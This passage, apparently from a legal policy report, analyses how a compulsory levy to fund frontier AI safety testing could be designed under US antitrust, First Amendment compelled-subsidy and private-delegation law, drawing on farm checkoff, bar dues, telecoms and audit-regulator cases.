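The rule for ending a levy can also differ. Under a separate U.S. law for kiwifruit, a vote ends the levy only if those who want to end it are a majority of voters and account for more than half of the volume that voters produce or import. If an AI levy copied this rule, A and B could not end it if C, D and E wanted to keep it, even though A and B have 70% of the revenue. So although a double majority protects dissenters before a levy starts, requiring one to end the levy can keep them in it even when firms with most of the revenue want to leave. A law meant to protect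 dissenters would require a double majority to continue the levy as well as to start it.

### Antitrust limits on a common charge

Developers that try to agree on a charge before any law requires one have to consider the Sherman Act, the main federal law against agreements that restrain competition. The AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed looks fairly safe, because each developer would still set its own prices. If developers agreed to add the same safety surcharge to every customer's bill, they would be fixing part of their prices, which is normally illegal even when the purpose is good.

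Requiring the fund's approval before anyone could release a model would also carry legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that commitments between developers to slow down can count as agreements to restrict output or innovation. The federal statute on cooperative research gives such commitments only partial protection.

There is little official guidance. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reported in October 2026 that current and former antitrust officials have since said that existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation. The Justice Department has offered to meet developers that have concerns. Its 2014 joint statement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on sharing cybersecurity information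 is one possible model, but it covers technical information about threats, so it would help more with an incident database than with a common charge. Guidance also doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

Developers disagree about whether they need more protection from antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety work, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI thinks its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

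The same article reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. If the Banks-Schiff proposal became law, it would protect the exchange of warnings, but developers that agreed on a common charge would probably still have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

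A compulsory levy avoids most of these problems, because a company that pays what the law requires is not making an agreement with its rivals. Developers can also generally lobby together for such a law. Congress could explicitly exempt a federal levy from antitrust law. States cannot change federal antitrust law, but they are immune from it when they replace competition with their own regulation. They can lose that immunity by letting an industry regulate itself, as North Carolina did with dentistry.

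North Carolina law required six of the eight members of the state's dental board to be practising dentists. After dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering those businesses to stop, and they left the market. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the board had no antitrust immunity. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the board. The supervisor cannot be active in the market and must have the power to veto or change the board's anticompetitive decisions. It must also review the substance of each one, not merely be able to.

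Suppose New York let a board of five developers choose the levy rate, the tests and a standard surcharge for customers. If the Department of Financial Services only read the board's minutes, the board would have no antitrust immunity. It would probably be immune if state law clearly authorised the scheme and officials examined each decision and changed those that did not serve the state's policy. A lack of immunity would not make the levy illegal, but the board would have to defend its decisions as if they were private agreements between competitors. The current RAISE Act avoids this problem because the department divides the costs itself.

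### Could established developers use a vote against entrants?

A levy can bind companies that didn't exist when it was approved. Under the 1996 Act, only producers who owe the levy and were active during a period the Secretary chooses can vote. A producer that enters the market just after the vote must pay on terms it didn't vote on, and may wait almost seven years for the next vote. If AI developers had approved a levy under the same rules in 2019, it could have bound Anthropic, founded in 2021, until 2026.

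Established developers could use that time to make entry harder, for instance by voting for a large flat fee or an expensive set of compulsory tests. aicentral notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said of the proposed antitrust waiver that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect large firms from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the developers' request as a ruse. None of this shows that a levy would have the same effect, but the incentive is similar.

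In the milk case, Justice Roberts argued in dissent that the order put smaller dealers at the mercy of their larger competitors. Dealers that also sold milk outside the New York area could value that milk at almost any price they chose when they calculated the average they owed farmers. Dealers that sold only in New York couldn't do this. In September 1938, one large cooperative, the Dairymen's League, paid its farmers $1.75 per hundred pounds, while the order's uniform price was $1.87.

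An AI levy could have the same flaw if it applied only to AI revenue. A large company that sells AI as part of an office software package could assign most of the price to the other software, while a start-up that sells only access to its model would owe the levy on all its sales. The law would need a rule for valuing AI in a package, so that companies could not choose the figure themselves.

Lawmakers can also protect entrants by exempting small companies, although a company that does not owe the levy might have no vote on the rules that will apply when it grows. They can write the formula for dividing costs into the statute, so that nobody can vote for a flat fee. They can set aside more than 10% of the money for refunds. They can also require a new vote every two years, or whenever another company crosses the threshold, but frequent votes would make the fund's income less certain, which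 is a problem for a test facility with permanent staff.

Some protections in the 1996 Act are worth copying. A checkoff board cannot spend levy money to influence legislation, except to recommend changes to its own order. Under a similar rule, established AI firms could not use an entrant's payments to lobby against it. The Act also makes most information that producers submit confidential, and anyone who wilfully discloses it can face up to a year in prison. It would be safer still for AI developers to send their revenue and computing power figures to a government office, so that no board member could see a competitor's. Finally, the Act gives no power to control production. A similar clause in an AI levy would leave decisions about releasing models to a regulator, rather than to a fund that a developer's competitors might influence.

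The simplest protection is not to hold a vote. In farming, a vote shows whether thousands of producers think a programme is worth its cost. With five developers, officials can ask each one, and a single firm changing sides may decide a vote. A legislature can set the charge itself, as New York and Illinois have done, and still consult developers without giving any group of them power to bind the others.

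## Can a developer refuse to fund speech it rejects?

A developer probably cannot refuse to pay for safety tests, even if it thinks they are useless. It would have a better case against a levy that paid a private organisation to spread a message, because the First Amendment can bar the government from making one private party pay for another's message. This compelled-subsidy doctrine limits states as well as Congress, so it applies to New York and Illinois.

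The doctrine on compelled funding of speech grew out of an older rule against making people speak. In 1943, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The older rule matters more for laws that require a developer to publish its own safety framework, because those laws make the developer itself speak. A levy takes only money, so the dispute is about what the money buys and who is speaking.

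### Lawyers and their compulsory dues

California used to make every lawyer in the state join and pay dues to the State Bar, which helped regulate the profession. Twenty-one members sued because the Bar also spent money on politics. For example, its conference of delegates had endorsed a gun-control initiative and a freeze on nuclear weapons.

In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with lawyers who objected to how the Bar spent their compulsory dues. The Bar could spend the dues on regulating lawyers or improving legal services, but not on political causes unrelated to those aims. Courts call spending "germane" if it serves the purpose that justified making people pay. Disciplining lawyers and proposing ethical codes are germane, but campaigning for gun control is not.

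The State Bar of California had argued that it was a government agency and could therefore take political positions, as governments do. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because most of the Bar's money came from dues, all its members were lawyers, and it mainly gave advice on governing the profession. California's Supreme Court made the final decisions on admission, disbarment and ethics rules. An AI safety body would be in much the same position if developers funded and ran it and it only recommended standards to a regulator.

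### Peaches, mushrooms and beef

The Court then decided three cases about farm advertising in eight years.

The first case concerned Californian nectarines, plums and peaches. Under a 1937 law, the Secretary of Agriculture could issue marketing orders, exempt from antitrust rules, that restricted the amount and quality of fruit companies could sell. The orders also required companies to pay for joint advertisements promoting Californian summer fruit as wholesome and delicious. Wileman Brothers & Elliott, a large producer, refused to pay, and a trial court ordered it and other companies to hand over $3.1 million.

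In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a mandatory charge on fruit companies that funded a shared advertising campaign. The majority reasoned that the companies could still run their own advertisements, that nobody was forced to speak, and that the campaign had no political or ideological message. It also stressed that the advertising was part of a wider scheme that had already replaced much of the competition in the fruit market with cooperation.

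Under a 1990 law, mushroom growers had to pay up to one cent a pound, and most of the money went on advertising mushrooms in general. United Foods, a Tennessee company, stopped paying in 1996 because it wanted to persuade shoppers that its own brand was better than the others. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company by six votes to three. The majority said the Court had never upheld a compelled subsidy in a programme whose "principal object is speech itself".

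A developer fighting an AI levy would argue, correctly, that its market is much more like the mushroom market than the peach market, because no government tells AI companies how many models to sell or at what price. But the government would have a good answer in *Keller*, where the Court let a state charge lawyers for regulating their profession even though lawyers also compete for clients. The mushroom growers won because their levy had almost no purpose apart from advertising.

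The next case concerned beef. Cattle producers had paid $1 for each animal sold since the 1980s, raising more than $1 billion by the time of the case. Much of this paid for advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Ranchers from South Dakota and Montana wanted to sell American grain-fed beef as superior, and objected that the campaign treated all beef as equal. The levy was practically identical to the one for mushrooms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Product "Check-off" Programs*, appeals courts had ruled against the beef, pork and dairy programmes and had rejected the argument that the advertisements were the government's own speech.

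In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court held that people have no First Amendment right to avoid funding what their government says, whether the money comes from general taxes or from a levy on one industry. An industry committee designed the beef advertising campaign at issue, but the majority treated it as government speech because Congress had set its message and the Department of Agriculture had the final say over every word. Department officials also attended the committee's meetings and rejected or rewrote some proposals.

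Justice Souter, joined by two colleagues in dissent, argued that voters cannot hold a government accountable for a message if they don't know that it comes from the government. Many of the advertisements carried the line "Funded by America's Beef Producers", so hardly anyone would guess that officials had approved them. He would have struck down the levy because the law did not require the government to put its name on the advertisements. The majority found no such requirement in the First Amendment.

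A legislature can therefore defend levy-funded speech by showing either that the speech is germane to a wider regulatory programme or that the government itself is speaking.

### Free-riding is a weak excuse for private speech

The main economic argument for an AI levy is that developers would otherwise free-ride. This can justify charging them for a test facility, but it does little to justify making them fund private speech.

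Mark Janus, a child support specialist employed by Illinois, had to pay $44.58 a month to a union he had refused to join. The state argued that he benefited from the union's bargaining and should not get it for nothing. Justice Alito rejected this argument for the majority in *Janus v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees, Council 31* (2018). He reasoned that if preventing free-riding justified compulsory fees, the government could make every doctor pay a group that lobbies for doctors. The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a compelled subsidy to serve a compelling interest that the state could not achieve by significantly less restrictive means.

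If a court applied that test to private reports funded by an AI levy, the state would do better to argue that the levy helps prevent catastrophes than that it shares costs fairly. It would still have trouble with the second half of the test, because a developer could answer that state officials could write the reports or that general taxes could pay for them.

The test might not apply. Alito's opinion overruled *Abood*, the 1977 union case on which *Keller* had relied, and opponents of compulsory bar dues have challenged *Keller* as well. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Freeman, Sandefur and colleagues (2025) asked the Supreme Court, on behalf of lawyers suing the Oregon State Bar, to subject compulsory bars to at least exacting scrutiny. The Court declined to hear the case on 30 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Crowe v. State Bar of Oregon*). That refusal does not endorse *Keller*,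 but lower courts remain bound by it.

In *Pomeroy v. Utah State Bar*, decided on 31 August 2026, the Tenth Circuit upheld a judgment in favour of Utah's compulsory bar association. The court accepted compulsory dues for regulating lawyers and improving legal services, but warned that unrelated activities may sometimes violate members' rights.

The same court was due to hear a challenge to Oklahoma's bar on 17 September. The objector's lawyer thought his client would accept having to pay for the bar's regulatory work, according to KGOU's *Challenge to required Oklahoma Bar Association membership heads to federal appeals court* (2026). If even the opponents of compulsory dues concede this, a developer will find it hard to argue that it should not pay for regulatory testing.

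### What could the levy pay for?

#### Running tests

Most of the cost of testing a model goes to computers, secure buildings and people who try to make the model misbehave, which have little to do with speech. The majority in *Glickman* observed that inspection fees also leave a company with less to spend on its own advertising, and that this does not make the fees a free-speech problem.

Choosing a test expresses an opinion about what is dangerous, as a developer might argue, but so does choosing what to inspect in a restaurant kitchen. An evaluator's confidential report to a regulator is also speech of a kind, though it is about as germane to regulation as speech can be.

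The levy would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if the fund only scored models and advertised the scores. Lawmakers can avoid this by making the tests part of regulation. For example, a statute could require a regulator to review the results before a developer releases a model.

#### Publishing results that criticise a payer

A published report is clearly speech, and a developer will object most strongly when the report is about its own failures. But being criticized does not give it a special right to stop paying. The Court said in the mushroom case that even a minor disagreement with the message could support an objection, while in the beef case strong disagreement would not have helped the ranchers because the government was speaking.

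Who writes the report therefore matters more than its tone. If CAISI writes a report and publishes it in its own name, the developer has to help pay for it. If a private evaluator such as Apollo Research writes and publishes the report independently, a court would probably treat it as private speech, and the government would have to show that the report was germane to the levy's purpose. That should be easy for a finding that a model's safeguards failed in 30 out of 100 attempts, but much harder for an essay arguing that the developer should not exist.

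The report's label also matters. The Supreme Court left open whether ranchers could sue if an advertisement seemed to speak for them personally, but it found the phrase "America's Beef Producers" too vague to identify anyone. That reasoning may not apply to AI, because there are few large developers and many readers could name them. A report credited to "America's frontier AI developers" would seem to come from companies that may have voted against the levy and think the report is wrong.

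The Oregon case shows that this is a real risk. The bar's magazine had published statements critical of Donald Trump, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, found a violation of one lawyer's freedom of association because they implied that members agreed. The ABA Journal's *Mandatory bar violated lawyer's association rights, but remedy 'need not be drastic'* reported the ruling. A final judgment limiting the bar followed, according to Right Now Oregon's *Oregon State Bar Loses First Amendment Challenge After Funding Partisan Political Advocacy* (2026). (The site co-produces a programme hosted by one of the plaintiffs, and its account is openly on their side.)

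This problem is easy to fix. The cover can name the agency or evaluator that wrote the report and say that the companies paying the levy did not approve it. The law should also leave developers free to publish a reply, since the fruit companies lost partly because they were free to speak for themselves.

#### Writing safety standards

A draft standard is also speech because it recommends how developers should behave. But *Keller* expressly allowed compulsory dues to pay for proposing ethical codes, and an AI safety standard is a close equivalent. If New York's DIGIT office paid a private body to draft a method for testing jailbreaks, developers would be paying for technical advice to their regulator. Once DIGIT adopted the method as a rule, the rule would be the government's own.

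A developer that thinks the levy funds a bad method would still have to pay it, because the First Amendment does not guarantee that the money will be well spent.

The subject of the standard could change this. A private standard for how chatbots should discuss abortion would be difficult to defend as part of a law about catastrophic risks. If the government wrote that standard itself, developers could not object to funding it, but they would have a strong objection to making their models follow it, based on the older rule against compelled speech.

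#### Campaigning for stricter law

A private body should not spend levy money on lobbying unrelated to the levy's purpose. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the Texas bar for lobbying that was not germane to regulating lawyers. The court also found that the bar had not adequately told members how it spent their dues, according to *Paxton Commends 5th Circuit's Decision Upholding First Amendment Rights*, from the Texas Attorney General's Office.

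Louisiana's bar responded to the Texas ruling by stopping almost all of its work on legislation. A member continued his existing suit against the bar, and in *Boudreaux v. LA State Bar Assoc* the Fifth Circuit still found that some of the bar's speech was not germane. An organisation that comments on many subjects will find it hard to stay within the germaneness rule, so an AI fund would be safer with a short list of permitted activities.

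The list could still include technical advice to lawmakers. An evaluator might tell Congress that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some dangerous models, which is close to the professional advice that *Keller* allowed. Television advertisements in favour of New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would not qualify. Many cases would fall in between, and the Court admitted in *Keller* that the line between permitted and forbidden spending would not always be easy to find.

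*Johanns* suggests that developers would have no First Amendment right to withhold their money if a government agency ran the campaign instead. Congress could still forbid such campaigns by statute, as it largely has for farm checkoff boards.

#### Limiting the damage from a mistake

If a fund spent some money improperly, a developer would not necessarily get its whole payment back. For example, if five developers contributed equally to a $50 million fund and it spent $1 million on campaigning, $200,000 of each developer's $10 million payment would have gone to the campaign. Under the procedure *Keller* recommended, the fund would explain its charges, let an impartial person hear objections promptly, and keep the disputed money separate until that person decides.

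Letting a developer opt out of funding speech it rejects only works if the fund can identify that spending. In the Illinois union case, non-members had to pay 78% of full dues, a fee that covered lobbying, advertising and social activities. An AI fund that defined "testing" as loosely would risk lawsuits.

The law should also state that if a court strikes down one use of the money, the rest of the levy remains in force. Before the Supreme Court upheld the beef levy, a trial judge had blocked all collection, even from ranchers willing to pay, because making the levy voluntary would have required rewriting the Act. The judge also refused refunds because it would cost too much to work out how much of each payment had funded the objectionable speech. Separate accounts and a severability clause would make both outcomes less likely.

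### Legal safety against independence

Justice Breyer, dissenting in the mushroom case, warned that the decision would encourage governments to take more control of programmes that provide information. Four years later, the Court upheld the beef levy because officials controlled every word of the advertising it funded.

Government control of the message is fairly harmless in beef advertising, since people don't expect advertisements to be impartial. But a safety report is valuable only if readers believe that evaluators would have reached the same findings about any company. If officials can rewrite the report, they can soften a finding about a developer the president likes or delay one that embarrasses the government. The reports of White House influence over CAISI make this a practical concern.

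A legislature has at least three ways to arrange publication.

| Arrangement | Legal position | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| An agency approves every word | Very strong, because the government is speaking | Political pressure on the agency |
| A private evaluator publishes freely, using levy money | Less certain, because the speech must be germane and may face exacting scrutiny | Pressure from whoever controls the fund |
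| The levy pays for tests, and other money pays for the private report | Strong, because the levy pays for little private speech | Dependence on donors or on annual public funding |

An agency that signs off reports without really reading them might combine the drawbacks of agency control and independent evaluation. United Foods claimed that the government's approval of mushroom advertisements was only a formality. The Court did not have to decide whether that would matter, but it called this one of the difficult issues that a government-speech defence would raise. An agency that promised never to change an evaluator's text would face a similar argument.

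The third arrangement looks best, with one addition. The agency should publish a short official result in its own name, and the evaluator should have a contractual right to publish its own account, except for details that would help an attacker. If the agency announced that a model had passed and the evaluator reported 30 serious failures, everyone could see the disagreement. Officials could still present the official result misleadingly, but they would find it much harder to hide the evidence.

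Paying for publication separately from the levy should not cost much, because writing up a test is usually far cheaper than running it. Under the union and bar cases, organisations may spend voluntary contributions on speech that compulsory payments could not fund, although a developer could make the fair economic point that the levy frees the evaluator's other money for publishing. The evaluator would need to keep the two kinds of money apart and find a donor or legislature willing to pay for reports it could not edit.

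## Can private organisations set, hold or receive levy money?

A private organisation can help calculate an AI safety levy, send the bills and hold the money, as long as a government agency makes the binding decisions. It can also receive the money if the public gets something in return. It cannot safely set the rate by itself. When a legislature or agency gives a private body the power to make binding decisions, lawyers call it private delegation. Most of the American case law on private delegation comes from industries such as coal, telephones, cotton and horse racing.

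### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Congress would probably let an agency set the exact rate of an AI levy, because the cost of testing will change from year to year. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make law, but it may let an agency fill in the details if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy to follow and limits to stay within.

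The Supreme Court applied this rule to a safety charge in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989). Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to make pipeline companies pay for administering two pipeline safety laws. For 1986 the Secretary charged $23.99 per mile of gas pipeline and $6.41 per mile of pipeline carrying hazardous liquids, according to the Justice Department's brief in the case. Mid-America was billed $53,023.52 and disputed that Congress could delegate its taxing power as freely as its other powers.

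The justices unanimously ruled against the company. Congress had limited whom the Secretary could charge and what the money could pay for. It had also listed the measures the Secretary could use to divide the charge among companies, such as revenue or miles of pipe, and had capped the total at 105% of what it appropriated for the work. An AI levy could copy these provisions almost line by line, using revenue and computing power instead of miles of pipe.

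Pipeline fees had a cap, so *Skinner* left some doubt about a levy without one. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) removed most of that doubt. The case was about the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A 1996 law requires telecoms companies to pay for it. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue to get a percentage called the contribution factor:

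contribution factor = projected expenses ÷ projected revenue

If the fund needs $2 billion and the companies expect to earn $8 billion, the factor is 25%. A company that expects to earn $100 million then owes $25 million. The factor for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, asked the FCC to set it at zero and then sued. It argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress must set a rate or a maximum for any tax.

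Six justices disagreed. The 1996 law requires contributions that are "sufficient" to support the subsidies, and Justice Kagan's majority opinion read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Someone asked to order sufficient food for five people has not done so if they order 500 boxes of pizza. She added that a numerical limit can be useless. Under the challengers' theory, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, but could not tell it to collect only what a carefully defined programme costs.

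The word "sufficient" limits the FCC only because Congress also described what the money was for. The services must be essential, affordable and already used by most households, and the law names the groups that may get help. An AI levy would need a similar description. A court could check the levy against a purpose such as "an amount sufficient to test large frontier developers' models for catastrophic risks and to keep a public incident database". Broader wording, such as "an amount sufficient to promote AI safety", might also survive, since the Court has struck down only two federal statutes for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935, but it would needlessly invite a lawsuit. Congress would not have to list the tests, because the majority also accepted that the subsidised services could evolve with technology.

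The Court also held that the delegation analysis is the same whether a charge is a tax or a fee. That distinction still determines whether an agency has any power to collect the money, but once Congress has clearly granted that power, proving that the levy is a tax does not help a developer challenge the delegation.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented, arguing that only elected representatives may decide which taxes the government collects and at what rates. Congress can easily satisfy both the majority and the dissent by defining the programme carefully and adding a realistic cap, say $200 million a year. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but warned that he would have more trouble with a delegation to an independent agency, whose leaders the president cannot remove at will. It would therefore be legally safer for an ordinary department such as Commerce to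 run the levy than a new independent commission, though this would give the president more influence over the testing.

### What a private administrator may do

The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit owned by an association of telecoms companies, runs the fund for the FCC. It bills the association's members, distributes the money and produces the forecasts used to set the contribution factor. Consumers' Research argued that this gave a private body the power to tax. It compared the arrangement to the coal law that the Court struck down in 1936, which let most of the industry set wages and hours for the rest.

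Congress had already responded to the 1936 ruling with a replacement law. Under it, boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices to a federal agency, which could approve, reject or change them. Companies that stayed outside the scheme faced a 19.5% tax on their coal, so they were under strong pressure to join. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority and supervision.

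In 2025 the Court put the telephone company in the same category. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to one of the company's decisions can have the FCC review it afresh. The company must send the FCC its cost estimates at least 60 days before each quarter and its revenue total at least 30 days before. The FCC can change these figures before it publishes the contribution factor, and can change the factor for 14 days afterwards.

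The challengers replied that the FCC nearly always accepts the figures, so its approval is a formality. The majority thought this didn't matter as long as the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Former commissioners had also told the Court that the company shares its projections informally first, so disagreements may happen in private.

This is a generous standard, and an AI fund should not rely on it too heavily. Adding up phone companies' revenue involves no judgement, and the FCC's rules already settle who gets a subsidy and how much. The administrator of an AI fund might have to decide whether biological or cyber risks deserve more of next year's money, which is a policy choice. The Commerce Department could avoid the problem by adopting a yearly test plan and asking the administrator only to estimate its cost.

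Antitrust law gives a state another reason to supervise closely. If the state approves the decisions of a board of developers without reading them, it might satisfy the nondelegation rule, but the board might still lose its antitrust immunity.

In the telephone case, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit called the company wholly subordinate to the FCC, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Article I Leading Case* recounts, but the full court then struck down the scheme. It thought that Congress's loose instructions and the FCC's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional together, even if neither was alone. The Supreme Court also rejected that theory. Justice Jackson went further and doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation at all.

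Holding the money is less controversial than setting the rate, but it creates practical risks. The Universal Service Fund used to keep its cash in a private bank account, which held about $9 billion when the Government Accountability Office criticised the arrangement in 2017. The FCC moved the money to the Treasury the next year, and the private company kept running the programme. An AI fund could keep its money at the Treasury under private administration from the start, but the law would need to let it spend the money without a yearly vote in Congress. The Supreme Court accepted funding without a yearly vote for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024, holding that Congress need only identify the source of the money and its purpose.

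### Where private power went too far

In the 1990s Texas let a private foundation run a campaign against the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, with nobody in government having the final say. Farmers can get rid of the beetle only if everyone in an area takes part. FindLaw's *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen* describes how the legislature authorised the foundation, subject to a vote by the growers, to charge growers, borrow money and destroy private property.

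The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that this violated the state constitution. It set out eight questions for judging a private delegation:

1. Does a state agency or another branch of government meaningfully review the body's decisions?
2. Do the people affected have adequate representation?
3. Does the body only make rules, or does it also apply them to individuals?
4. Do its members have a financial or personal interest that conflicts with their public role?
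5. Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
6. Is its power narrow in duration, extent and subject?
7. Does it have special qualifications for the task?
8. Has the legislature given it adequate standards?

The foundation failed partly because no state agency meaningfully reviewed its charges and debts, according to LexPlug's summary of *Lewellen*. The growers' vote did not make up for this. A separate opinion, included in Cetient's copy of *Lewellen*, stressed that no single fault was fatal. The judge objected to a privately managed body, "little more than a posse", that had very broad instructions and little supervision.

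Texas courts have kept using the test. A 2001 opinion by the Texas Attorney General explains how the state's Supreme Court applied it in striking down a law on water quality zones that gave private landowners too much power. A defect of this kind is easy to repair. The legislature quickly amended the cotton law so that the programme could continue, according to *Delegations to Private Entities* (2001), which concludes that people had probably exaggerated the danger to other programmes.

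*Lewellen* does not bind courts outside Texas, but New York has its own precedent. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), the state's highest court struck down a law that let the Jockey Club, a private corporation, decide who could get a racing licence. If New York let the Frontier Model Forum set the RAISE Act charge and decide which developers owed it, a developer suing over the charge would cite *Fink* prominently.

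### Who may punish a developer that doesn't pay?

A private organisation that bills developers is doing mostly administrative work, but one that fines them is exercising government power. This distinction has become the main issue in a long dispute about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that Congress put in charge of racetrack safety and doping rules in 2020. The Fifth Circuit objected that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not review the authority's policy choices, so Congress amended the law in 2022 to let the FTC cancel, change or add to the authority's rules.

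That solved only part of the problem. After the telephone ruling, the Supreme Court told three appeals courts to reconsider cases about the authority. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law on 17 December 2025 (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026). On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit found the rulemaking system constitutional but the enforcement system unconstitutional (Thornton, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*, 2026). According to the Daily Racing Form, the authority could issue subpoenas, carry out searches and impose fines without the FTC's approval, and the court held that a body with those powers "does not operate under that agency's 'authority and surveillance'".

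The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again when Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* described the split that summer. The authority was still operating, although an injunction protected racing in Louisiana from its enforcement. The docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that Oklahoma and others asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) dates its response to 28 August.

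The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers, has faced a similar legal challenge. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to it. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, which would have put the firm out of business before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review the decision. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that the expulsion probably violated the rule on private delegation. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case, but let the rest of FINRA's proceedings continue. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

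FINRA's fees are a risky model for an AI fund. Under federal securities law, FINRA can put many fee changes into effect as soon as it files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The *Alpine* ruling was about expulsion and did not change this system. But the majority in the telephone case relied on the administrator's figures having no effect until the FCC approved them. A new AI levy should therefore take effect only after a government agency approves it.

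It would also be safer for the government, rather than the private administrator, to enforce payment. If a developer owed $10 million and refused to pay, the administrator could send a reminder and then refer the debt to the Commerce Department, which would decide whether to impose a fine or go to court.

Lawmakers also have to decide who appoints the administrator's directors. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the horse-racing authority's directors hold enough federal power to count as officers of the United States, so the president, a department head or a court should have appointed them. The Fifth Circuit had rejected this argument because the authority is private. Cato's reply is persuasive, because otherwise Congress could avoid the Constitution's appointment rules by creating a corporation. Letting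 the Secretary of Commerce appoint the directors would remove the issue with almost no downside.

### The audit regulator

The closest working model for an AI evaluation body is probably the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. It registers, inspects and can discipline the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. By law it is a non-profit corporation, so it can pay more than the civil service. The same freedom would help an AI evaluator compete with private labs for staff.

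Most of the money comes from a compulsory charge called the accounting support fee. Listed companies pay according to their market value, and brokers and dealers have paid a share since a 2010 reform. If listed companies together owed $300 million and were worth $60 trillion, a company worth $600 billion would pay about $3 million. Under the board's rules, an auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its fee is overdue. The fee is easy to collect because listed companies need an audit.

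The board proposes its own budget, but the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee. Fines pay for scholarships for accounting students instead of adding to the board's income, so inspectors have no financial reason to find fault. An AI fund should treat fines the same way.

The fee funds the PCAOB's checks on auditors' work, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. In AI, the equivalent would be a levy that pays officials to check the work of independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private reviewers in the FRONTIER Act, which developers would continue to hire. That would catch some lenient reviews, but it is less ambitious than pooled payment.

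A small accounting firm challenged the board's structure and partly won. The SEC appointed the board's members and could remove them only for serious misconduct, while the president could remove the SEC's own commissioners only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this double protection left the president with too little control. The Court said in 2025 that each layer of protection made the other's effect worse. The 2010 ruling let the SEC remove members at will, and the board and its fee continued.

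The parties to that case agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever the 2002 law called it. The board is therefore a good model for a government body that pays private-sector salaries, but a poor precedent for letting a truly private body regulate.

The board is also exposed to politics. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision because it did not meet the rules for budget bills. The board's chair left that July after the SEC's chairman asked for her resignation. The SEC then approved a budget of about $362 million for 2026, down from about $400 million. The board was still a separate body in early 2026. Its compulsory fee spared it from yearly votes in Congress but did not protect it from the SEC, which approves its budget.

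### Who may receive the money?

A government may want to pay a private organisation to do the work that a levy funds. The basic limit, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Loan Association v. Topeka* (1874), is that a government may tax only for a public purpose. In the 1870s the city of Topeka, Kansas, gave a manufacturer $100,000 in bonds for setting up a bridge factory there. The city later refused to pay the interest, and a lender that had bought the bonds sued. The Court ruled that the bonds were void because taxpayers would have had to repay them to help a private business, which the justices regarded as robbery in legal form.

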